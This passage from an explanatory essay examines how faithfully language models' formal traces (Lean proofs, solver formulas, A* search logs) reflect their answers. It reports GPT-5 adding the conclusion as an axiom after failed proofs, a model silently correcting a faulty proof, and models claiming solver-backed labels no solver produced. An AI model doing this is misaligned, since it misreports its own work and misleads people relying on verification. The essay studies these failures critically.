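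These additions tended to follow failed proof attempts. On problems where GPT-5 added an axiom in some runs but not in others, it averaged 2.06 proof attempts in the runs with an added axiom and 1.31 in the rest. The experiment's design probably encouraged this. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model could not go back and correct the translation if the first stage had left out something the proof needed. The prompt did, however, allow it to answer "uncertain".

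DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms only twice. Its errors usually came from mistranslating the premises in the first stage, so the files from the two stages matched. A program that compares the two files will find GPT-5's extra axioms every time, but it can't find R1's mistranslations. Kim and colleagues give no count of these, so it is hard to say which model translated less faithfully overall.

#### Medals in Tokyo

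Their Case 177 shows both failures. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to test is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. The label is "true", but a formal proof also needs a rule that if an event took place somewhere and a country won the most medals there, the country won the most medals at that event.

GPT-5 faithfully translated the premise as a fact about a place, but that fact alone could not prove a conclusion about an event. GPT-5 added the conclusion itself as an axiom instead of adding a rule to connect the two, and Lean accepted the proof. GPT-5 still answered "uncertain", apparently because it detected that the axiom was illegitimate.

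R1 translated the premise as a fact about the Olympics, in the same words as the conclusion. The proof was then a single trivial step, and R1 answered "true". R1's plain-language trace included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but the judge missed the problem.

R1 gave the right answer even though its translation was worse than that of the model that answered incorrectly. Most readers would probably understand "in Tokyo" as R1 did, but its translation left out the inference the problem was meant to test. R1's Lean proof is valid but doesn't show why winning in Tokyo amounts to winning at the Olympics.

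#### A design by Max

In Case 41, from the one-pass runs, the conclusion is about "a design by Max", which means one that Max created. R1 translated it with the predicate `Adores`, as if Max liked the design. The kernel treats a predicate's name as an arbitrary label, so it can't detect the error. This ordinary mistranslation is an example of Harnad's problem of how symbols get their meaning.

The trace again contained more than the proof. R1 wrote that it had interpreted the phrase "as referring to designs adored by Max". It also concluded in the trace that the answer was uncertain, but then answered "true", when the correct answer was "false". The judge, which received the premises, the conclusion and the Lean code, missed the switch from making to adoring.

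In both cases R1's informal trace described the questionable step, so a reader could have found it there. That is a point in favour of plain-language traces, even if they often leave out other kinds of causes, such as hints.

### Translating there and back

One way to look for mistranslations without knowing the correct formula is to translate it back. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. A language model turns a rule x into a formula, turns the formula back into English, and then turns that English into a second formula:

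x → y₁ → x′ → y₂

Each step is a separate call, so the model has no access to the original rule when it writes y₂. The solver Z3 then checks whether y₁ and y₂ are logically equivalent by searching for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

On the first try, the two formulas agreed for between 45% and 67% of the rules, depending on the model (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2) and the area of law. When the formulas disagreed, a model tried to identify which of the three steps had gone wrong and repaired that step, up to three times. This raised agreement to between 79% and 86%. GPT-5.2 diagnosed errors poorly and attributed them to the first step almost every time. When Claude did the diagnosis for GPT-5.2, agreement reached 91% on the traffic rules and 95% on the others.

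A disagreement does not prove that y₁ is wrong. Many of the rules that repair did not fix contained exceptions, which suspend a duty under some condition. The model would restate an exception in English as a positive rule and then formalize the opposite of the intended meaning, so the first formula may have been right.

Agreement between the two formulas is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the more accurate the later translations are, the more reliably they preserve a mistake from the first. Suppose the model drops the "not" from "Every dumpus is not red" and writes a formula for "every dumpus is red". If it then translates that formula into English and back without error, the two formulas match and the check passes, because neither of these later translations uses the original sentence.

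Amrollahi and colleagues treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient, and they added a separate check that compares the original rule x with the English version x′, which could catch the missing "not". They used a small language model to detect pairs that contradicted each other or seemed unrelated, which they call drift. Across all their experiments, the model detected drift in 16% of the rules that passed the equivalence check and 29% of those that failed. Passing is therefore some evidence of a faithful translation, but not much. The small model is unreliable on legal language, so the 16% is not a precise error rate.

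*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) addresses the same weakness by comparing the English with the formula clause by clause, in both directions, to find anything missing or added. This should help catch dropped conditions. But comparing English with a formula again relies on a language model's judgment, and Case 41 shows how that can fail.

### When the theorem is real mathematics

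Mathematicians have an advantage over people who formalize traffic law, because mathlib already carefully defines most of the common concepts. A model that writes about prime numbers doesn't have to invent a predicate for "prime". It also needs no axioms beyond the standard ones, so a conclusion added as an axiom would be easy to spot in the list of axioms. The remaining risk is mainly in the theorem statement.

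In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians learning Lean, explains what readers should ask about such code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists the post's four questions: whether the Lean statement matches the written one, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. A second kernel is useful because a kernel is a program and can have bugs. Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs.

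The question about the statement is the one a computer can't settle. As an example, the post gives a plausible attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement is intended to mean that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any exponent n of at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, although Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

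Someone would eventually notice that error, because nobody can prove a false statement. An error that makes the statement too easy is worse. If someone required the numbers to be positive but also added the condition that c is smaller than a, then aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ. The theorem would be true, easy to prove and of no interest, and the kernel would accept a proof of it just as it would accept a proof of the real one.

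An expert can spot such a mistake in a single line, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the statement. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

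This argument has some merit, although it sounds circular. If one of the groups were defined wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete, and the classification would then be false and have no proof. The argument doesn't apply to the cat puzzle, because a wrong axiom there makes the conclusion easier to prove.

#### The written proof and the Lean proof

Even when the statement is right, Lean checks only the proof in the code. Mathematicians usually read a different proof, written in English and ordinary notation. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model corrected the factorization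 without saying so and returned code that compiled. The successful check therefore did not support the written proof.

They found similar differences in a much more important result. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and released Lean code with it. One lemma in the paper controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the code is weaker because it needs m + 5, and its proof is somewhat different. Another estimate has a different bound and a different proof in the code.

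Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but that the lemmas and arguments in the paper still need the usual review. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They also show that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This result is about the general problem and doesn't rule out carefully checking a particular paper.

### Why the theorem holds, and how the model found it

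A valid proof justifies its conclusion, but some proofs explain more than others. Bastounis and colleagues give a small example about symmetric matrices, which are grids of numbers where the entry in row i and column j equals the entry in row j and column i. If you multiply a symmetric matrix by itself and add up the numbers on the diagonal of the result, the total is never negative. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), the total is 18.

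The written proof changes to coordinates in which every off-diagonal entry is zero, so the total becomes a sum of squares. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model wrote a more direct one. Each term in the total is an entry multiplied by its mirror image across the diagonal. The two are equal, so each term is a square. In the example, 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 18.

Both proofs are correct, but a reader learns something different from each. The direct proof makes it easy to see why the theorem requires symmetry. In the grid with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), for example, the mirror-image entries have opposite signs, and the total is −2. The kernel doesn't check whether a proof makes this visible, or whether it is the proof somebody asked for.

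When a proof is very long, people can know that a theorem holds but have little idea why. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that there now seems to be little doubt about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, although its written proof is "mostly incomprehensible". They describe most of the write-ups in the October release as "impenetrable". They also write that the 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem probably have little lasting value, since nobody seriously doubted the theorem. They value a formal proof if people can use it to generalize a result, connect it to others or improve the concepts in it.

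They don't think AI-generated mathematics has to be like this. They praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, a problem about distances between points, and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because both added to understanding and other mathematicians built on them. Clancey's students had a related complaint about MYCIN, whose rules were reliable but came without reasons. A Lean proof is better in that it contains all the reasons, but a reader may not be able to find them.

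The finished code is poor evidence of how the model found the proof, which is a separate question from whether the proof is correct. The file contains no failed attempts and no record of which ideas came from the model's training text. It would be the same whether the model worked out the key step itself or reproduced it from someone's paper. This matters to mathematicians, who care about credit. According to Avigad and colleagues, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement angered many of them partly because of concerns about where the ideas had come from, which proof checking could not have settled.

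The explanation that accompanies a proof may not come from the system that found it. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's prover translates a problem into Lean and proves it there, after which human mathematicians add an academic explanation. Their explanation may be an excellent guide to the proof, but it is their reading of the result and doesn't describe how the prover found it.

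A log of the model's attempts would be more informative. Models often write a proof, receive Lean's error messages and try again, with each rejected version as input for the next. Kim and colleagues could connect GPT-5's added axioms with earlier failures only because they had counted the attempts. But even a complete log would not show why the model tried what it did.

### From the checked result to the reported answer

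Claire's program computed the answer that the user received, but in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the model wrote its own answer on a last line after the Lean code. That answer could differ from what the model had proved. In the Tokyo case, Lean accepted GPT-5's proof of the conclusion, but GPT-5 answered "uncertain". A fixed rule that reported "true" whenever the proof compiled would have prevented this mismatch, but it would also have reported "true" for every conclusion that GPT-5 had simply assumed.

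The same gap exists whenever a language model puts a formal result into words. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* points out that a solver's certificate covers its verdict on a formula, not the sentence the user reads.

In mathematics, the reported answer is usually a paper's main theorem. According to the Xena post, 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release come with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, though the post still calls this result an impressive achievement. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the whole conjecture, but a reader who knows only that the paper comes with Lean code could easily assume it does.

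## Contracts in formal logic: models that reason in symbols without a solver

Some methods use formal notation but no solver or proof checker. The language model translates the question into symbols and then does the inference itself. Its trace can still look just like the record of a solver's run.

Working without a solver has practical advantages. A language model can continue from a badly written formula that a solver would reject, and it can use information the translator left out because the original question is still in its prompt. But for the same reasons, the formulas no longer determine the answer the way Claire's program did.

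### SymbCoT: one model in four roles

*Faithful Logical Reasoning via Symbolic Chain-of-Thought* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2024) introduced SymbCoT, a method that prompts a language model to play four roles in turn. The translator writes the premises and the question as formulas, and the planner lays out steps from the premises to the question. The "solver", which is also the language model, carries out these steps using the rules of logic. The verifier then compares the formulas with the English and checks that each step is valid.

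Their example is about the leaderboard of a golf tournament, the 1992 du Maurier Classic. There was a six-way tie, and one person in it was from Belgium. Descampe is from Belgium and is on the leaderboard. Was Descampe in the tie? With an ordinary chain of thought, the model concluded that she was. With SymbCoT, it first wrote:

- ∃x (Tie(x, sixWay) ∧ From(x, Belgium)): somebody in the six-way tie is from Belgium
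- Leaderboard(Descampe, 1992DuMaurierClassic) ∧ From(Descampe, Belgium)

Nothing in these formulas identifies the Belgian in the tie as Descampe, and the model correctly answered that the matter is unknown. The notation makes this gap easier to see, but it's hard to tell whether the model found it by applying the rules of logic to the formulas or by rereading the English more carefully.

Xu, Fei and colleagues claim that SymbCoT makes reasoning "more faithful, flexible, and explainable", but most of their evidence is about accuracy. With GPT-4, SymbCoT scored 99.6% on the invented-word puzzles, compared with 83.2% for Logic-LM, and 83.3% on FOLIO, compared with 78.9%. On the law school questions, SymbCoT leads 43.9% to 43.0% in the main results, but a chart in the same paper puts its score at 41.3%, which would place it behind Logic-LM.

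They also report that SymbCoT "executed" 100% of its formulas, while Logic-LM executed only about a third on the law school questions. No program ran SymbCoT's formulas, so none could reject them, which makes the 100% less impressive. An error message from a solver at least alerts the user to a problem in the translation.

They checked the reasoning as well as the answers, and counted a correct answer as faithful if valid and reasonable steps led to it, but this tests validity rather than faithfulness.

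The verifier is a weak safeguard because it is the same model that wrote the formulas and the steps. *SymStep* (2026) objects to a related method on these grounds, noting that errors can go undetected when a model checks its own claims. Removing SymbCoT's verifier lowered accuracy on FOLIO from 83.3% to 76.5% but made no real difference on ProofWriter. A later test of SymbCoT, *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025), found that translation errors, which the verifier is meant to catch, were still a major source of failures on FOLIO and the law school questions. The traces also often used irrelevant premises and redundant steps, which make the important steps harder to find.

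### Function calls that no program runs

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, use a lighter notation and a single reply. Their prompt numbers each sentence of the problem as a rule and includes worked examples in which the model keeps a list of known facts, called KB for "knowledge base". For the Stella puzzle, a trace in this style would look roughly like this:

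```
KB = {Stella is a dumpus}
F(KB(Stella is a dumpus), Rule1) => Stella is not red
KB = {Stella is a dumpus, Stella is not red}
Validate(Question = Stella is red, KB(Stella is not red)) = False
```

F is supposed to infer a new fact from known facts and a rule, and Validate to compare the question with the facts, but no code exists for either function. The model writes both the call and its result. If it wrote `True` at the end of the last line, nothing would raise an error.

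According to Nguyen and colleagues, the format improves the "transparency, interpretability, and analyzability" of the model's reasoning. It makes a trace easier to check, because each step names the rule it is supposed to follow from. But they mainly measured accuracy. On ProofWriter, the format raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 57.8% to 78.7%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 44.8% to 68.7%.

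On FOLIO, all three open-weight models did worse with the symbolic format than with an ordinary chain of thought, and Qwen3-14B fell from 74.0% to 65.2%. Nguyen and colleagues explain that in ordinary traces the models used facts the problem did not supply, such as that the tennis player Djokovic is famous and an athlete. With the symbolic format, the models kept to the stated rules, which suits a logic puzzle but lowered accuracy on problems about the real world.

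Nguyen and colleagues also plotted the model's internal activity and found that symbols such as "=>" clustered separately from ordinary words such as "cat". The model evidently processes the symbols differently, but this doesn't show that its answer depended on the lines containing them. They acknowledge that accuracy alone doesn't measure faithfulness or interpretability, and they suggest adding human evaluations. Human readers could judge whether the traces are clear and valid, but they couldn't tell whether the model used them.

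### A clause about confidential information

Another way to test a model's symbolic reasoning is to give the same formulas to a solver and compare the results. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) did this with non-disclosure agreements, in which people or companies promise to keep information secret. The clauses come from ContractNLI, a dataset that Koreeda and Manning (2021) built from 607 real agreements. Each example pairs a premise P, taken from a contract, with a hypothesis H about what the contract provides. The task is to decide whether P entails H, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

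Wang and colleagues define these labels by a test that a solver can run. A set of formulas is unsatisfiable if no possible situation makes all of them true.

- Entailment: P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, so H cannot be false when P is true.
- Contradiction: P ∧ H is unsatisfiable, so H cannot be true when P is true.
- Neutral: everything else.

In one of their examples, the recipient must use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The hypothesis is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. In simplified form, with x standing for a purpose:

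- P: ∀x (MayUse(x) → DisclosedFor(x))
- H: ∀x (MayUse(x) → Stated(x))

To test for entailment, the solver looks for a situation where P is true and H is false. Suppose the agreement mentions only a possible merger, but one company later sends the other data to get a quote for repairs. The recipient may use the data for the quote, which is the purpose of the disclosure, so P is true. The agreement doesn't mention repairs, so H is false. P therefore doesn't entail H. It doesn't contradict H either, because both are true if the company sends the data for the merger, so the label is neutral.

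The result changes if we add the assumption that the agreement states every purpose for which a party discloses information:

- A: ∀x (DisclosedFor(x) → Stated(x))

P and A together entail H. If H were false, the recipient would be allowed to use the information for some purpose that the agreement does not state. But by P, that would be a purpose of the disclosure, and by A, the agreement would state it, which is a contradiction.

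### Where lawyers and logic disagree

Many lawyers would supply an assumption like A automatically, and the original ContractNLI labels reflect such readings. Hitachi, which developed the dataset, says the annotators consulted attorneys and paralegals. Wang and colleagues relabelled part of the dataset using the stricter test. Of the 109 labels they changed, 71 went from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral. Only 18 went from neutral to one of the other two labels.

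In *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, Wang and Gilpin (2026) stress that the original labels in such cases "are not errors". Legal interpretation allows background knowledge, while formal logic requires people to write it down. For example, lawyers normally assume that contractual duties exclude illegal conduct even if the contract doesn't mention it, but a solver won't make that assumption.

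The strict labels depend on judgment too. One premise covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Wang and colleagues label as neutral the hypothesis that this may include "verbally conveyed information", because it requires assuming that speech is one of those ways or forms. Others could reasonably reply that the words already include speech. The two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and a logician settled the disagreements, most of which were between entailment and neutral.

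For some of the neutral examples, they also wrote a second hypothesis that the premise did settle, which brought the set to 610 examples. The paper reports 400 relabelled examples before this step, but its label totals for that stage add up to 500. The 500 is probably the size of the whole set before the additions, since 295 neutral labels out of 610 gives the 48% that the paper reports for always answering "neutral".

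### Five models and one solver

Wang and colleagues compared three approaches. In plain classification, the model read the annotation guidelines and chose a label. In the other two, the model first translated the premise and hypothesis into logic. It then either chose a label by reasoning over the formulas or wrote Python code for Z3, which computed the label. If the code failed, the model received the error message and had up to three attempts to fix it.

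| Model | Plain classification | Model reasons over formulas | Z3 | Code still invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The first three columns of figures show accuracy against the strict labels. The last shows how often the code remained unusable after the repairs.

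Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. Compared with plain classification, it did so for only three of the five models, and only Claude's gain was large. The evidence is stronger when formal reasoning is compared with a second baseline, in which the models received the same prompt but answered directly. Every model scored higher with formulas than in this baseline, and Claude rose from 53.2% to 83.0%.

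The formulas also changed which mistakes the models made. In plain classification, every model's most common error was to call a neutral example an entailment. Claude did this on 20.3% of examples, but on only 8.9% when it reasoned over formulas. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) describes a similar weakness in ordinary chains of thought, which often missed the answer "uncertain". Writing formulas seems to make models more careful about what the text supports, but this doesn't show that they apply the rules of logic to the formulas.

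### Scope laundering

A model might write formulas P and H for the disclosure clause and report "entailment", as if a solver had shown that P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable. But running Z3 on those formulas turns up a situation like the one with the repairs, and the result is "neutral". Wang and colleagues use the term "scope laundering" for this kind of definite result, which appears to come from formal reasoning but isn't supported by an actual solver run.

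The paper found solver-inconsistent results in all five models. The rate was lowest for GPT-OSS, at 15.3%, and highest for Qwen, at 52.5%. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% if we leave out cases with invalid inputs, which suggests that much of the higher figure came from cases with no usable solver result to compare. The paper doesn't give separate rates for Claude, DeepSeek and Llama, or specify whether the percentages are shares of all examples or only of the definite answers. The main text calls the models' results "solver-consistent", but only the abstract's term, "solver-inconsistent", fits the definition.

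It matters a lot whether the models could have run the code. The paper says in one place that the prompt tells the model to classify "by running the solver", and in another that it tells the model to reason directly over the formulas. The appendix includes the annotation guidelines but not this prompt, and the paper doesn't mention a tool for running code. Without one, a model told to run Z3 could only predict what Z3 would return. It should still have made clear that it hadn't run anything, but the experiment would be at fault for its failure to run the solver.

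"Laundering" also suggests that the model reasoned informally and disguised the result. A mismatch with Z3 doesn't establish this, because the model may have applied the rules of logic incorrectly. Changing a formula while leaving the English alone would help to distinguish these explanations. If the model's label stayed the same after a change that should reverse it, the label probably came from the English.

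Whatever the cause, the label in these cases doesn't follow from the formulas that come with it. Someone who receives a label with a page of correct-looking formulas will reasonably assume that it does, as the answer followed from Claire's program.

In the opposite failure, which was much rarer, Z3 correctly returned entailment or contradiction, but the model overlooked a constraint in the formulas and answered incorrectly. Wang and colleagues call this implicit constraint blindness and report rates from 0.7% for GPT-OSS to 4.4% for Claude.

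### Why the solver scored lower

Z3 follows its rules without error, yet it scored lower than the models that wrote its input. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to assumptions missing from the formulas. Z3 returns "neutral" whenever the formulas neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, whereas a model supplies the missing assumptions from its general knowledge.

Their example of a contradiction shows how small such a gap can be. A clause requires the recipient to return all tangible information and confirm the destruction of electronic copies. The hypothesis is that the receiving party may keep some of the information. A reader can see that these conflict. But if the translator writes one predicate for "must return" and another for "may retain", Z3 treats them as unrelated unless a rule connects them. The translation must also state that "Recipient" and "Receiving Party" are the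 same company. Without those links, P ∧ H is satisfiable and the result is "neutral".

Wang and colleagues scored every method against the new, strict labels, so "neutral" was the right answer for the 71 examples relabeled from entailment to neutral, and the change did not lower the solver's score. The solver lost points where the annotators thought the text settled the matter but the formulas left out something needed to derive the answer. When a model answered "entailment" in such a case, it was right about the contract, even though its formulas did not justify the answer.

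Invalid code explains much of the rest of the difference. For DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen, the paper's figures are consistent only if invalid code counts as a wrong answer. On the examples with valid code, DeepSeek's accuracy with Z3 rises from 45.3% to about 59%. GPT-OSS's rises from 60.3% to about 64%, which is nearly the same as when it reasoned over the formulas itself. GPT-OSS was also about as likely as the solver to call an entailment neutral, so the solver being stricter can't explain much of the difference in its case.

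Claude's figures are the hardest to interpret. Its code always ran eventually, and its errors with Z3, broken down by type, add up to 12.0% of examples. That would mean an accuracy of 88%, higher than the 83.0% for Claude's own reasoning. But the paper gives an overall error rate of 25.5%, and elsewhere uses the same number for how often Claude's code had errors. Until somebody resolves this discrepancy, Claude's results are poor evidence that a model reasons more accurately than a solver.

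*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also found that the effect of a solver depends on the kind of question. In tests of five models, translating questions for a solver like Z3 raised accuracy by as much as 34.8% on logical tasks and lowered it by as much as 44.5% on factual ones. Contracts require both logic and background knowledge, so it is not surprising that the translation is the weak point.

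A translator can also add content that isn't in the premise. Wang and colleagues told the models to write down the assumptions that a contract normally carries. For a clause that only requires each party to return materials on request, the formulas added permissions and "survival" clauses, which keep duties in force after an agreement ends. A solver will accept these additions and derive valid conclusions from them, as with the axioms that GPT-5 added to its Lean proofs.

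### A question for the lawyer

Wang and colleagues propose leaving these decisions to lawyers. When the solver returns "neutral", the system would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the result to entailment or contradiction, and show these assumptions to a lawyer. In Wang and Gilpin's version, the lawyer would then answer the question "does standard contract law or the contractual context implicitly establish this assumption?"

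For the clause about disclosure, the system could show assumption A to a lawyer, who would judge whether the agreement states every purpose for which the parties disclose information. If it does, the hypothesis follows, and if not, the contract really does leave the matter open. The lawyer wouldn't have to list all the relevant background knowledge in advance or reread the whole contract. Wang and Gilpin add that a result needing many complicated assumptions probably involves a difficult question of interpretation.

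This would improve the explanation as well as the answer. The record would show which conclusion follows from the text, which assumption it also needs, and that a lawyer accepted that assumption. MYCIN similarly relied on a doctor to judge whether a patient was a "compromised host", but its designers had to write that question in advance, whereas this system would derive its question from the gap in the proof.

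Wang and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal, and "smallest" can't be the only requirement. Assuming the hypothesis H is always enough to prove it, as in the Lean example about the cat, but asking the lawyer whether H is true would just repeat the original question. The system therefore needs sensible candidates, which Wang and colleagues suggest language models could propose with the help of structured legal knowledge. A model would also have to translate the assumption accurately back into English for the lawyer.

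The proposal also takes effect only when the solver returns "neutral". If the translator has invented a survival clause and the solver has used it to reach a definite result, no gap remains to prompt a question. The lawyer would also need a list of the assumptions already in the formulas, similar to the premises that Feng and colleagues' VeriCoT system lists for people to accept or reject.

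## Maze solving: models trained on the steps of a search algorithm

In the contract study, Wang and colleagues could compare a model's label with Z3's, but they had no list of the steps the model should have written. Mazes allow a stricter comparison because a conventional algorithm can print a list of the small steps it takes to solve one. A language model can learn to write the same kind of list, and a program can then check every line.

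Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained models this way at Meta, using the A* (pronounced "A-star") algorithm. On more than 90% of the test mazes, the models reproduced A*'s whole record, thousands of tokens long, without one wrong token. Models trained to write the record also found correct paths more often than models trained to write only the paths, especially when training examples were scarce. These results suggested that the models had learned to search, but a group at Arizona State University later checked the traces more closely and came to doubt it.

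### How A* finds a path

A* keeps two lists of cells. The open list holds cells it has found but not yet explored, and the closed list holds cells it has explored. For every cell it records g, the number of steps from the start, and h, an estimate of the steps still to go. In a maze, h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, as if there were no walls:

h = |x − x of the goal| + |y − y of the goal|

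At each step, A* takes the cell on the open list with the lowest g + h, moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it moves the goal to the closed list. Because h never overestimates the distance to the goal, A* finds a shortest path.

Lehnert and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid. The start is (0, 2), the goal is (1, 0), and there is a wall at (1, 2). In their notation, "create" adds a cell to the open list and "close" moves it to the closed list. The two numbers marked with a c are g and h.

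| Line of the trace | Open list afterwards | Closed list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | (0,2) | empty |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | empty | (0,2) |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | (0,1) | (0,2) |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | empty | (0,2), (0,1) |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | (0,0) | (0,2), (0,1) |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | (0,0), (1,1) | (0,2), (0,1) |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | (1,1) | (0,2), (0,1), (0,0) |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | (1,1), (1,0) | (0,2), (0,1), (0,0) |
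| close 1 0 c3 c0 | (1,1) | (0,2), (0,1), (0,0), (1,0) |

Following each cell back to the one it was reached from gives the path (0,2), (0,1), (0,0), (1,0). Every total in this grid is 3, so A* had to break a tie between (0,0) and (1,1). If it had closed (1,1) instead, and the cell to the right of that, (2,1), had been free, it would have added the goal with a total of 3 + 0 = 3 and (2,1) with 3 + 2 = 5. It would then have closed the goal first and never explored (2,1), which leads away from the goal.

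When A* prints this trace, the trace is faithful by construction, like MYCIN's, but a language model may write the same lines without using them to find the path.

### Replaying a trace

*Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses a checker that carries out each trace line by line on its own open and closed lists and rejects the whole trace if it finds a single error. If a model wrote "close 1 0 c3 c0" right after closing (0,1), the checker would reject the trace because (1,0) is not on the open list yet. It also rejects lines it can't parse, moves into walls, jumps to cells that aren't adjacent, traces that never close the goal, and final paths that differ from the one the trace produces.

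The checker's list of errors, however, does not include closing a cell whose total isn't the lowest, and Stechly and colleagues did not require the shortest path. A valid trace is therefore a legal search that reaches the goal, but not always the search A* would have made.

They trained models of about 380 million parameters, small by current standards, from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, each paired with its A* trace and its path. One model learned from mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two cells. Another learned from mazes in the style of Lehnert and colleagues, with walls scattered at random over 30% to 50% of the grid. They tested the models on 1,000 mazes of each of five types: those two, loop-free mazes from Kruskal's algorithm, loop-free mazes from depth-first search, and open, cave-like mazes from a method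 called the drunkard's walk.

| Training mazes | Measure | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Correct paths | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Valid traces among these | 97.7% | 97.2% | 92.0% | – | – |
| Random walls | Correct paths | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| | Valid traces among these | 89.0% | 93.0% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.1% |

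On the type of maze each model was trained on, nearly all of the Wilson model's correct paths had valid traces, but almost one in five of the random-walls model's correct paths had an invalid trace. Stechly and colleagues also ran their checker on the models that Lehnert and colleagues had trained and found many correct paths with invalid traces.

They conclude that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct path, because if it did, every correct path would have a valid trace. This reasoning is backwards, because how well valid traces predict correct paths depends on how often a valid trace is followed by a correct path.

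Their breakdown of errors is more useful here. Across all five maze types, 42.6% of the Wilson model's responses had no error, and another 8.2% contained a legal search followed by a path that did not match it. So after about one legal search in six, the model gave a different path from the one its trace led to. Most of these paths must have been wrong, because correct paths with invalid traces made up less than 3% of all responses. Some of the mismatches may be slips in copying out a long path, but a solver makes this kind of mismatch between trace and answer impossible.

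The Wilson model also hadn't learned A* in any general sense. It solved none of the mazes with loops, which A* handles as well as mazes without them. On 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, where A* would hardly have to search, the model found 5 correct paths and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

#### Longer problems

To test the effect of difficulty, Stechly and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, 67.8% of the model's paths were correct, and 87.9% of the correct paths had valid traces. On mazes with traces of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, 35.0% of paths were correct, and 61.7% of those had valid traces. At 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the figures were 16.2% and 51.8%, the latter based on only about 80 correct paths.

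Some of this fall comes from the all-or-nothing standard. Each line takes five tokens, so the longest traces have roughly 850 lines. If errors occurred at random, one wrong line in about 1,200 would be enough to invalidate half of them. But at the error rate the model had on familiar mazes, roughly 78% of the longest traces should have been valid, and only 52% were. The model therefore also made more errors per step on unfamiliar problems, though most of its steps were probably still right.

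### Traces from the wrong maze

To test whether models need correct traces, Stechly and colleagues shuffled the traces in the training data, so that each maze kept its correct path but was paired with another maze's trace. A model trained on these examples learned to write an orderly search of some other maze, with a different start, goal and walls, and then the correct path through the maze in the prompt.

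The table gives the share of correct paths for each kind of training.

| Training mazes | Traces in training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| | Correct | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
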